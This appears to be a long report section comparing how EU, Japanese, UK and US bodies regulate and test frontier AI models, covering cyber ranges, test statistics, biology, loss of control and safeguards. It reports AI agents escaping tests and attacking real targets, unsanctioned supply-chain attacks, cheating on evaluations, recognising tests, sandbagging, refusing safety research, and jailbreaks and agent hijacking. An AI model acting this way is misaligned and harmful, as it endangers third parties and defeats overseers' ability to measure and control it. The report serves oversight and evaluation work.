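The summer's hacking incidents led the Commission to speak more sharply. On 11 September its spokesman Thomas Regnier told AI companies to "get their house in order" and reminded them that the Commission could recall a model (Cornelißen, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026). In October the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic. The Office had found the documents the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

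According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), by late November the Commission had asked both companies for more information on how many incidents there had been, which of them affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new frontier models were becoming harder to monitor. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, three civil society groups urged EU leaders to go further, from evaluations to fines and removal from the market.

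Lawyers dispute whether the Act covers these incidents at all (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). One likely difficulty is that the Act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI agent that hacked Hugging Face had escaped from a test. The Commission could answer that the developers also sell systemic-risk models in Europe and must manage those models' risks from development onwards. If the companies' reading prevails, the Act will be weakest while a dangerous model is still inside the laboratory.

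### Staff and outside testers

The Commission planned for about 140 people when it organised the Office in 2024, and by 2025 the Office had more than 125. AISI had over 100 technical staff by then, while the Office's total also includes lawyers, economists and people who promote the use of AI in European industry. Only one of the Office's original five units dealt with AI safety. The think tank Pour Demain judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030, Lawfare reports. The Commission has since been adding staff, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*.

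The Office buys some of the expertise it lacks. In 2025 the Commission invited bids for just over €9 million of technical help with AI safety, divided into lots that included chemical and biological risks, hacking, loss of control and manipulation. Contractors were to model how each kind of harm might happen and build tests for it. The contracts are worth roughly an eighth of what AISI spends in a year, so they can supplement an in-house team but hardly replace one.

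The Office can also consult a scientific panel of 60 independent experts. It has appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). Under the Act, the panel can formally alert the Office to a dangerous model, which gives the Office grounds to evaluate it. Employees of AI companies can report violations through a confidential whistleblower tool. The tool costs little but may prove valuable, since the Office otherwise relies heavily on what companies choose to write down.

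### A Japanese institute made of other bodies

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida ordered the creation of Japan's institute in December 2023, and it opened on 14 February 2024. The government placed it in the Information-technology Promotion Agency (IPA), which already worked on software and cybersecurity under the economy ministry. The first director, Akiko Murakami, had been an AI researcher at IBM Japan and still held a senior post at the insurer Sompo in 2026.

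The Japanese Cabinet Office's founding plan, *AIセーフティ・インスティテュート（AISI）の今後の活動について* (2024), lists ten ministries and agencies as participants, including the Cabinet Office, the National Security Secretariat, the police, the Digital Agency, and the foreign, economy and defence ministries. Four national research bodies, including RIKEN, joined them. The health, agriculture and transport ministries joined later.

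A council of the ministries was to settle government policy two or three times a year, while a steering committee under Murakami met monthly. Five small teams inside IPA did the daily work. Japan AISI had to consult the relevant ministries about its position before dealing with foreign institutes. This arrangement suits an organisation that gathers and spreads knowledge from many places, but it is slow for deciding whether to test a model due for release within a week.

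The first year's timetable contained a translation of an American risk management framework, a comparison of that framework with Japan's guidelines for business, and guides to evaluating AI systems. It included no test of any particular frontier model.

The Cabinet Office's *AISI機能強化の方向性（案）*, an April 2026 plan for strengthening Japan AISI, concludes that the institute had produced only guides for companies because it lacked staff and money. According to the plan, the institute did not have the people or equipment to build evaluation tools or test models itself, and it had not looked for backdoors or deliberate malfunctions. NEC and other contractors had built its automated testing tool. A national research institute had made a set of Japanese-language safety data, which Japan AISI then gave to other countries under its own name.

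### From 31 people towards 200

In that April plan the Cabinet Office counted 31 staff, including people who also had jobs elsewhere. Britain had more than 200. The American centre has 34, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026), though it can call on other federal agencies.

In December 2025, Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi ordered a large expansion of Japan's institute, with a target of 200 staff, the size of Britain's institute. The plan aims for 60 people in the financial year 2026 and 100 by 2028, but gives no date for reaching 200. Funding has grown faster than staffing. A supplementary budget provided ¥8.8 billion, about 23 times the previous year's ¥380 million. At the exchange rate used in the Cabinet Office's comparison, that is about £44 million, or two-thirds of the 2025 annual budget of Britain's AISI. However, the money is a one-off sum, and part of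 it pays for research on robot safety.

Some of the new staff will come from other ministries. The Cabinet Office asked them for 13 officials, including five to work on guidelines for sectors such as health care and finance, and three to work on AI security. Such officials typically stay for one or two years, so many would leave soon after learning the job. The governing Liberal Democratic Party had proposed letting Japan AISI pay experts more than civil servants earn, as AISI does.

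The party also wants developers around the world to commission Japan AISI to test frontier models before release. As a first step, Anthropic and the institute signed a memorandum of cooperation on 29 October 2025, agreeing to share information about evaluations and develop tools together. The Cabinet Office's summary of the memorandum does not mention access to unreleased models, but its plan includes testing new products from companies that have signed such memoranda.

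### A law without fines, and its revision

Japan's parliament passed the AI Promotion Act in May 2025, and the Act came fully into force on 1 September. *人工知能関連技術の研究開発及び活用の推進に関する法律（ＡＩ法）*, the Cabinet Office's official page on the law, explains that Japan passed it because the country was behind in developing and using AI and because many of its people were uneasy about the risks. The Act set up a strategy headquarters made up of the whole cabinet and led by the prime minister.

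Japan's AI law has two provisions on companies. Article 7 asks businesses that use AI to cooperate with government policy. Article 16 has the government study cases in which improper use of AI has harmed people's rights, and give companies guidance and advice. Neither carries a penalty, as 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026) explains.

This approach can work well when companies want to stay on good terms with the government. But Article 16 applies to harm that has already occurred, so it's a poor fit for a model that could help with a biological attack but hasn't yet done so. When a government working group met on 28 October 2026 to review the law, one member said that voluntary information-gathering worked in some areas but not in others. Another doubted whether the government could demand a report when harm was only possible.

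The working group proposed binding rules only for AI above a certain level of performance, and only for certain risks, such as cyberattacks and chemical or biological terrorism. Providers of this AI would have to take safety measures and report to the government, which could issue first a recommendation and then a binding order. Existing laws and guidelines would cover everything else.

A government panel outlined a bill to amend Japan's AI law on 27 November, according to Tuoi Tre News' *Japan to revise AI law to introduce penalties* (2026). The bill would penalise companies, including foreign ones, only for defying an order or a duty to report, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). It partly aims to deal with AI that escapes human control, according to IT之家's *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), which relays the Japanese news agency Kyodo. Japan AISI's 2024 guide did not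 list that danger separately, so official fears in Tokyo have moved closer to those in London and Brussels.

The working group had not settled on a computing threshold. Its members considered the EU's 10²⁵ operations and the 10²⁶ in California's law. One member objected that the computing a model needs will keep falling, and wanted to measure abilities as well. That would give Japan AISI an important role in doing the measuring.

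### One developer refuses

Suppose a Californian company finishes a model that is excellent at hacking. It plans to sell the model worldwide in 30 days and refuses to let any foreign government test it first.

| | Brussels | Tokyo under the 2025 law | Tokyo under the November outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning about the model | Developer must notify | No duty to notify | Duty to report, details open |
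| Getting information | Can demand it | Can ask | Can demand it |
| Testing the model | Can demand access | Needs consent | Not among the listed powers |
| Changing or stopping it | Can order it | Can advise | Can recommend, then order |
| Penalty for refusing | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None | Yes, for defying a reporting duty or an order |

The AI Office should already know about the model, because the company has to announce it during development. Officials could send a request for information the same day. The company might reply that the Act doesn't yet cover a model that is still in testing, and that dispute could easily last longer than the 30 days. If the company has signed the Code of Practice, it must at least give the Office a risk report by release day.

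Once the model is on sale in Europe, the Office has much firmer legal authority. It can demand access, have its own staff or outside experts test the model, and order changes if they find a serious danger. The company has a right to be heard before it is fined, and it can go to court afterwards. The Office sent its first requests in August 2026, and three months later the Commission was still asking questions. A compulsory test would therefore probably take months, and criminals could be using the model by then.

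The fine alone might not deter a company racing its rivals, because three per cent of annual turnover is about eleven days' revenue. Losing the European market would hurt far more. But if the company chose not to sell in Europe, the Office would have almost no power over it. Criminals elsewhere could still use the model against European hospitals.

Japan AISI could call the company the same afternoon, but if the company still refused, the institute could not legally compel it to hand over the model. Ministers could warn Japanese banks and power companies to prepare, and ask the US or UK government for any results it was free to share. The Japanese government could also use its buying power. It planned to give more than 100,000 officials access to its own AI system, Gennai, from May 2026, and could decline to buy from a company that refused tests.

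The amended law would let the Japanese government demand a report and, if necessary, issue an order. It isn't clear that the government could order the company to hand over the model, and the Diet has not yet passed the bill. If a model were due out in 30 days, neither the EU nor Japan could count on testing it before release. The EU could fine the company afterwards for refusing, which Japan cannot yet do.

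### Objections to the two designs

Critics of the AI Office complain that it is slow and short of specialists. A regulator that can demand a 300-page risk report still needs people who can spot what is missing from it. The open letter of November 2026 objects more specifically that the strictest duties depend on what developers declare about themselves, and argues that the EU needs people who can verify claims about computing power and test results.

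Defenders of the Office can answer that it doesn't have to test every model, because developers know that it could. Most of the relevant developers signed the code before the Commission had any power to fine them. Some of the slowness also protects companies from arbitrary decisions, which matters when an official can order a product off the market. These are fair defences of the Office's procedure, but they don't justify its staffing. If the Office never carries out a convincing evaluation of its own, companies will have less and less reason to fear one.

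Japan's weakness is its lack of leverage over the foreign developers who make most of the models it is concerned about. Members of the working group feared that if Japan could not enforce its new rules abroad, the burden would fall mainly on Japanese companies. They also asked what to do about an open-weight model when nobody can identify a developer to fine.

The large American developers are easier to reach. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all gave evidence to the working group in November, the first two through their Japanese branches, and a company with staff and customers in Tokyo has business to lose there. Japan can also offer developers safety checks in Japanese in return for access. Developers in California and testers in London work mainly in English, and a safeguard that holds in English may fail in Japanese. The Cabinet Office is spending part of the new budget on ways to check the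 safety of Japanese-language output, and a company that wants to sell to Japanese hospitals and banks has good reason to want those checks done before its customers find failures.

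## How the institutes test a model

In November 2026 AISI had four days to test an unreleased version of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. It tested whether the model could break into Zero Energy, a simulated company network, without human help. Evaluations of other dangers go through much the same stages, from the agreement with the developer to the report for ministers.

### Access and the choice of threat

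The tester and the developer first agree on which version of the model the tester will get, for how long and with which safeguards. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, reports that AISI had the model from 10 to 13 November with its cyber safeguards switched off. Testers ask for this to learn what the model could do for someone who steals it or gets around the safeguards. Checking whether the safeguards hold requires separate tests.

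Four days is short compared with the EU's Code of Practice, which suggests about 20 working days for most evaluations of serious risks. OpenAI published the model's system card, the document describing its abilities and risks, on 17 November, so testers would have had little time to investigate a surprise on the last day. AISI copes partly by building its tests before the model arrives and partly by testing again after release. CAISI can test open-weight models more easily because anyone can download them.

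Next, the testers decide which harm they are worried about and who might cause it. For hacking, AISI used to adapt public "capture the flag" puzzles, in which the hacker looks for a hidden piece of text. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved on because the puzzles were too simple and unrealistic, and rarely included the monitoring that a real intruder has to avoid. AISI now starts from a model of the risk and builds cyber ranges, which are whole simulated networks with different operating systems and defensive tools.

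### Three simulated networks

AISI has reported results on three ranges since April 2026, and models have now solved all of them.

| Range | What it simulates | Deliberate way in? | First complete solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | A small, weakly defended company network | Yes | Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts |
| Cooling Tower | An industrial control system | Yes | A newer version of Mythos Preview, May 2026, in 3 of 10 attempts |
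| Zero Energy | A research company with stronger defences | No | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, reported in December 2026, in every completed run |

In the older ranges, the builders hid a weak route for the model to find, so the score depended partly on how well they hid it. Zero Energy has no planted route. AISI built it with the security firm SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design, according to the technical report that Constantin cites. The work took five months. Without a planted route, the builders can't know whether the network can be breached until somebody breaks in, so a model's failure would be hard to interpret.

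AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 of its runs. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and a technical fault stopped the twelfth. The older GPT-5.6 Sol never succeeded. A typical successful run took GPT-6.2 Astra 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. The widely quoted figures of 5 hours 18 minutes and $50 come from the best run.

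According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI's testers were most struck by how the two models formed hypotheses about the network, tested them and built their own tools, which AISI had not seen in its ranges before.

The testers also set up the network incorrectly, so the models could reach more internal systems from the start than AISI had planned. The models still had no passwords, but they were in roughly the position of an intruder who already has a foothold. The result is therefore better evidence of what they can do inside a network than of whether they can get into one. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately in the next version.

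### Running the model with tools

A language model only produces text, so testers have to connect it to a computer. A program gives the model its task, and the model replies with a command. The program runs the command in a sandbox, a sealed-off part of the computer, and sends back the output. The model uses the output to write its next command. This continues until the model succeeds or reaches a limit on time or tokens, the word fragments it reads and writes.

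AISI's own program for testing models is Inspect, which it has offered free since spring 2024. An evaluation in Inspect has three main parts: a set of tasks, a "solver" that determines how the model works on them, and a "scorer" that marks the result. A tester can swap one model for another and leave the rest unchanged. Inspect also keeps a full transcript of each run so that someone else can check the marking. AISI added dozens of ready-made evaluations in November 2024, and later released a toolkit for building sandboxes and tools for searching long transcripts.

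Apollo Research and METR, two non-profits that test AI models, use Inspect, as does the research group Epoch AI. NIST has published an Inspect version of a test for agent hijacking, in which someone hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Shared software makes it much easier to repeat another tester's work, but results can still differ because testers choose their own prompts and limits.

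The limits strongly affect the results. AISI gave Mythos Preview up to 100 million tokens per attempt on The Last Ones, and its performance was still improving when it reached that limit, according to The Decoder, a German technology news site. In a separate study, AISI found that raising the limits changed both the scores and how fast the best models appeared to be improving. A failure therefore shows only that the model couldn't do the task within the limits set. AISI attaches this caveat to GPT-5.6 Sol's failures on Zero Energy and describes its results there as "a floor, not a ceiling".

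Testing a model that is good at hacking is also dangerous for people outside the test. On 28 July 2026, AISI's security team noticed unusual data leaving its research systems. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the AI agents being tested had access to the open internet and that the testers had disabled some safety filters. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent went beyond its task and targeted real people and organisations. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it and published an account a week later.

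AISI has since tightened its security, and it blocked internet access throughout the Zero Energy test. This protects outsiders, but a model that can't look anything up or download a tool may do worse than it would if a criminal were using it with internet access. Testers will probably have to accept that their results may understate what the model can do.

### Scoring

Hacking tests are fairly easy to score because the model either gets the protected data or doesn't. Testers can also give partial credit for the steps a model completes. The Last Ones, for example, has 32 steps, and Mythos Preview completed 22 on average in April, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. The later steps take longer and require more specialist knowledge, so a model that has reached step 16 has done much less than half the work.

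Written answers, such as a plan for a laboratory experiment, are harder to mark. Experts can mark them, but they are slow and expensive, so testers often have another language model apply the experts' marking scheme. This model makes mistakes, and AISI has developed a statistical method for estimating how reliable the model is.

Someone also has to read the transcripts to check for cheating, which AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found in all of its cyber evaluations. A model that finds the answer through an unintended shortcut passes the test without having the skill. A raw score can therefore be too high if cheating isn't corrected for, or too low if the model was given a tight budget.

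### What 6 successes in 10 attempts establish

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the newer version of Mythos Preview solved The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts. Ten attempts are too few to show that the model succeeds 60% of the time.

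If the model's true success rate is *p* and the runs don't affect each other, the chance of exactly 6 successes in 10 runs is 210 × *p*⁶ × (1 − *p*)⁴, where 210 is the number of ways to arrange six successes among ten runs.

| True success rate | Chance of exactly 6 successes in 10 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 0.6% |
| 30% | 3.7% |
| 50% | 20.5% |
| 60% | 25.1% |
| 80% | 8.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% |

A model with a true success rate of 50% would succeed in 6 of 10 attempts almost as often as one with a true rate of 60%. Statisticians usually express such uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value at least 95% of the time. For 6 successes in 10 attempts, the interval is 26% to 88%, and for 60 in 100 it is 50% to 70%.

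The six successes prove that the model can solve the range, but not that it usually does, or even that it is better than the April version, which succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a difference at least this large would still occur about 37% of the time. The newer version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, and this is better evidence of progress.

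Twelve successes in 12 runs are much more informative, with an interval from 74% to 100%. All 12 runs took place on the same network, though. A hundred more runs there would measure GPT-6.2 Astra's success rate on Zero Energy very precisely, but would add almost nothing about how it would perform on a hospital's network in Leeds. To learn that, AISI needs more test networks, which take months to build.

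A criminal who can keep trying needs only one success. If a model succeeds in 6 of 10 test attempts, the confidence interval for its true success rate starts at 26%. Even at that rate, it has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. On a live network, though, failed attempts might set off an alarm.

Test runs cost money and testers have only a short time with each model, so they can't repeat every test many times. AISI's free tool optstop continues a test while the result is uncertain and stops it once the estimate is precise or stable enough. NIST shows 95% intervals in its charts for the Chinese model Kimi K3. This is good practice, but press reports of the results rarely include the intervals.

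### Comparing the model with people

Test scores are hard for a minister to interpret without a human comparison, so AISI estimates how long a human expert would need for each task. Its estimate for The Last Ones is about 20 hours. AISI then calculates a model's time horizon from its results on many such tasks. If a model completes 80% of the tasks that take an expert an hour, and a smaller share of longer tasks, its 80% time horizon is one hour.

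AISI estimated that this horizon had doubled every 4.7 months, assuming 80% reliability and a limit of 2.5 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. Mythos Preview was allowed 40 times as many tokens on The Last Ones. A higher limit would lengthen the horizons and might change the doubling time, so results from different years are comparable only if testers keep the limit the same.

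Comparisons with humans are also easy to get wrong. Some coverage of Zero Energy compared the model's five hours with five months of human work. Thesis9 points out that the people had spent those months building the network and had not been asked to break into it.

### Reporting the result

The developer usually needs the results first, since it can still change the model or its safeguards. AISI concluded that its Zero Energy results supported OpenAI's rating of GPT-6.2 Astra as "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top tier of the company's risk scale. OpenAI released the model with tighter limits on high-risk cyber help and extra checks on anyone who wants fuller access. Outsiders can't easily tell how much AISI's test contributed to those decisions.

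Ministers and security agencies also receive results, and for two years very little was shared more widely. AISI's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) acknowledges that until then the institute had mainly shared its results within government and with AI companies. The institute now publishes much faster. The Zero Energy results came out on 1 December 2026, about two weeks after the model, and the NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), which told all organisations that their risks had changed.

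### Biology

Biology is one of the main subjects of the *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which draws on tests of more than 30 models. AISI's more expensive tests of biological knowledge come closer to measuring real harm. The cheapest test is a set of exam questions, on which models already outperform researchers with doctorates. In a harder test, the model has to plan an experiment or work out why one has failed. In the most expensive, volunteers attempt a task, and AISI compares those who have a model's help with those who don't.

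One study of this last kind asked non-experts to write a plan for recovering a virus, then tested in a laboratory whether the plans were feasible. Participants were almost five times as likely to produce a feasible plan with AI models as with the internet alone. This is worrying, but a person would also have to get the materials and do the laboratory work, which depends on manual skill and on noticing when something looks wrong. AISI has therefore studied novices in real laboratories. These studies come closer to testing the actual harm, but they have far fewer participants and take months, so a model may be out of date by the time they end.

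The AI Security Institute has also looked at specialised biological models, which work with proteins rather than language. In October 2026 it examined whether coding agents could rebuild published biological AI tools from limited information. If they can, restricting a dangerous tool to approved researchers gives less protection than its developer expects.

### Loss of control

AISI tests for loss of control by checking whether a model has the skills to escape human control and whether it tends to act against its instructions.

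*RepliBench*, which AISI published in April 2025, measures one such skill, self-replication. The tasks include obtaining computing power, copying a model's weights and staying on a machine. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, passed the hardest versions of 9 of the 20 task groups. To pass, a model needed a better than 50% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. This is a low bar, since a model that succeeds only 7% of the time clears it, but it is reasonable for this danger because a model would only have to escape once. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that success rates on AISI's replication tests rose from about 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025. The tasks are simplified and separate, so even a 100% success rate would not mean that a model could do everything in sequence on the real internet.

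AISI mostly uses simulations to study how models tend to behave. In September 2026 it reported simulations in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models did. In a supply-chain attack, an intruder tampers with software that other people will download. AISI has also tested whether models sabotage AI safety research while working on it. In 2025 it found no confirmed sabotage by the Anthropic models it tested, though they often refused to do the research.

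A model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In April 2026 AISI put OpenClaw, a freely available AI agent, in a sandbox on its own research platform. Despite the testers' countermeasures, the agent identified AISI by name, inferred who its human operator was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. A model that can do this can surely also tell that the company in a test scenario is fictional. The July incident is unusually strong evidence about models' tendencies because the agents targeted real people.

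A model could also hide its skills on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), an article by the law firm CMS, says the Trends Report found that models can do this when told to. Doing it without instructions would be much more serious. AISI tested whether sandbagging could be detected. One team trained five models, some of which secretly underperformed, and another team tried ten methods to pick those out but could not do so reliably. Further training on a correct example restored the hidden ability, but it sometimes improved the other models too, so an improvement didn't prove that a model had been sandbagging.

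That result makes access important, because testers can train an open-weight model as they like but can train a closed one only if the developer lets them. Few agreements seem to allow this. Four days of sending prompts would be unlikely to catch a model that is good at sandbagging. So far, the steep rise in measured abilities suggests that models are not sandbagging much, at least in hacking.

### Safeguard tests

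Institutes also test a model with its safeguards on and measure how often or how quickly a skilled attacker gets harmful help. By December 2025, AISI's experts had found a universal jailbreak, an attack that works across many kinds of harmful request, for every system they had tested. But between two models released six months apart, the time needed to find one for biological misuse rose from about 10 minutes to more than 7 hours.

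Safeguards that take an expert seven hours to break will deter a casual user but not a hostile state. Developers also cannot count on the effort required continuing to rise, because AISI reported in February 2026 that an automated method had got past some of the best-defended systems.

Developers publish their own figures. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of forbidden cyber requests in a set of jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one request in twelve. If attempts were independent, someone who made ten would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer. The refusal rate does not account for OpenAI's account monitoring, which should stop some people before their tenth attempt.

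CAISI also tests the safeguards of open-weight models, although users can remove these safeguards. NIST reports that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models, but seemed harder to hijack or jailbreak than other Chinese open-weight models.

Developers can rely less on removable safeguards if they leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it. AISI tested this on open-weight protein models and found that it worked well and did little damage to harmless abilities. But further training might teach the model the missing material.

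### CAISI and the Chinese models

CAISI has published most about Chinese models, which is part of its mandate. In its first big comparison, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published by NIST in autumn 2025, it tested three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) against American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models lagged in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common jailbreak, R1-0528 complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on R1-0528 were 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow a hijacker's instructions.

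CAISI also measured political content and found that DeepSeek's models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models. None of the other three institutes regularly tests for political content.

CAISI, an American agency with orders to defend American companies, has an obvious interest in finding that Chinese models are worse. Its security figures are probably sound, since other people can download the same models and repeat the tests. Its finding on cost depends more on the choice of task. CAISI compared the cost of reaching similar performance on its benchmarks. In AISI's network tests of July 2026, however, a later DeepSeek model was far cheaper to run than the closed models, though it did not get as far.

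The results go out of date within months. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking* found that this Moonshot AI model was the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025. CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro the following April (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, 2026) and then GLM-5.2. By July, Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3, had overtaken GLM-5.2 at hacking.

CAISI and AISI jointly tested Kimi K3 on The Last Ones. The trade news site TechInformed reports that Kimi K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. In ExploitBench, a model must turn 41 known weaknesses in browser software into working attacks. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting this. According to a 2026 summary on the website Tabbit, it scored 32% but never got as far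 as running code of its own choosing.

The institutes concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. That is a sensible reading of one success in ten attempts, since the institutes said only that the model could do this, not how often it would succeed.

Two months after the Kimi K3 assessment, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench. A test that every top model passes can't show which of them is best or how fast they are improving. AISI therefore keeps building harder ranges, but Zero Energy stayed difficult for much less time than it expected. A test can still be useful after the leading models have mastered it. The Last Ones no longer challenges the best closed models but is now about the right difficulty for open-weight ones.

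### From the test to real attacks

Zero Energy had automatic security controls but no people watching for intruders. It was also smaller than most company networks and had no cloud systems or real users. It is therefore uncertain how GPT-6.2 Astra would fare against a bank with a good security team.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that GPT-6 Astra succeeded every time in individual tests of attacking networks and of finding and exploiting weaknesses. It scored 52% on evading detection, almost the same as GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%. Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, while AISI later saw the same model break into Zero Energy in every finished run. The two results may not conflict, because the targets differed and AISI's models had that accidental head start. But together they suggest that the models have improved much more at breaking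 in than at staying unnoticed, a skill Zero Energy didn't measure.

The record of actual attacks is mixed. Epoch AI recounts that sceptics pointed to GPT-5.5, which did about as well as Mythos Preview on many cyber tests and was released to the public without causing a catastrophe. Martin (2026) reports in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates in late September 2026, but that nobody had yet seen a similar rise in attacks.

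Two months later the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. Martin (2026) writes in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that none of the weaknesses the attackers used were new. They combined ready-made hacking software with cheap open-weight models or resold access to closed ones, and targeted organisations that had neglected basic precautions. These attacks involved nothing like the original research that AISI saw in Zero Energy.

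The tests are therefore better as an early warning than as a measure of present harm. GPT-6 Astra came out in September 2026, so if open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, one that can break into a network like Zero Energy would appear between January and April 2027. This projection is rough because the lag was measured on easier tests. Still, it gives the hospital in Leeds a date to work towards, which a count of past attacks could not do.

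### Japan's guides and Europe's requirements

Japan AISI has so far mostly told others how to test. Its *Guide to Evaluation Perspectives on AI Safety* lists what to look for, and a companion guide, also published in September 2024, covers red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The red teaming guide begins with forming a team, preparing a test environment and agreeing whom to alert if something goes wrong. The team then writes scenarios of possible harm, works out how an attacker might cause them and tries the attacks. It reports the results, and the company fixes the problems and checks the fixes.

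These guides cover AI systems, meaning a model together with everything around it, while AISI's hacking tests mainly cover the model. If a hospital connects a chatbot to its patient records badly, the chatbot may reveal a diagnosis to the wrong person even if its model refuses to help hackers, and a test of the model alone would miss this. But a Japanese company that followed both guides carefully would learn little about whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon.

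Under the EU's Code of Practice, developers do most of the testing work. They can use many methods, including exam questions, simulations, red teaming and studies of how much a model helps people. They are expected to bring out a model's full abilities, watch for sandbagging and normally involve independent testers. AISI has set largely the same standards for itself. The main weakness of the EU's approach is that developers choose and run many of the tests on which their own products depend.

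All four bodies use or recommend adversarial attacks to find dangerous behaviour before users do. Their published work otherwise differs quite a lot.

| | UK | USA | EU | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who mostly runs the tests | AISI | CAISI | Developers, with outside testers | Companies that build or offer AI systems |
| Hacking and biology | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only in general terms |
| Simulated networks | Builds its own | Has used AISI's | Simulations among the accepted methods | Not in the guides |
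| Loss of control | Yes | Little published | Yes | Not a separate topic |
| Fairness and privacy | No longer a focus | No | Partly, through fundamental rights | Yes |
| Political content of foreign models | No | Yes | No | No |

The same product could therefore do well by Japan's guides and badly in AISI's tests, and both results could be correct. For example, a customer service chatbot might treat people fairly and keep their data private, but run on a model capable of taking over a small company's network.

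## How the institutes work together

The four bodies belong to a ten-member network that tries to make results from different institutes comparable. Its members have written shared guidance and published three joint tests. Some pairs of institutes also test new models together.

### The Network

The institutes launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in San Francisco on 21 November 2024. Its members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the USA. Kenya joined although it had not signed the Seoul statement six months earlier.

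In their mission statement, the members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes planned to share research, develop common testing methods, agree on how to interpret test results and help countries at every level of development. The statement qualifies each plan with "as appropriate" or "where appropriate", so a member could take part in all four without showing the others confidential results.

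In December 2025 the members met in San Diego and renamed the group the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain became its coordinator. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributed the new focus to the members' long-term priorities and the pace of AI development. The old name had probably also become awkward, because the British and American institutes had already dropped "Safety" from theirs.

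The narrower purpose made it easier for the Trump administration to stay in the Network. NIST's *International Consensus and Open Questions on Best Practices for Automated AI Evaluations* credits CAISI with founding it, although CAISI still had "Safety" in its name when the Network began.

### What the members agree on

In February 2026, the members set out eight points of agreement in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agreed that evaluators should decide what they want to learn before choosing a test. Evaluators should describe each evaluation separately, in enough detail for others to repeat it, and state how uncertain the result is. They should also check for errors, for example by reading transcripts, and write the main findings so that a non-specialist can follow them.

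Testers should also decide whether to measure the best a model can do or how it performs in ordinary use, and design the test accordingly. They should make tests realistic enough for the results to hold outside the laboratory. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in each.

Most scientists would find this list uncontroversial, but following it makes results from different institutes easier to compare.

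The members left five questions open:

- Should every evaluation start from a theory of how the model could cause harm?
- What should testers do first when they lack time or money?
- Which methods and results should they publish?
- How flexible should a standard report be?
- How should they test a whole AI system, such as a hospital chatbot connected to patient records?

UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarises answers that three members have since offered. France's institute recommends first identifying the decision a test should inform, and trying a cheap test before an expensive one. Singapore's recommends testing whole systems in realistic environments and marking the results with a mixture of fixed rules, language models and people. Canada's wants testers to be as open as possible about their aims and methods but to withhold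 dangerous details, such as biological weapons data.
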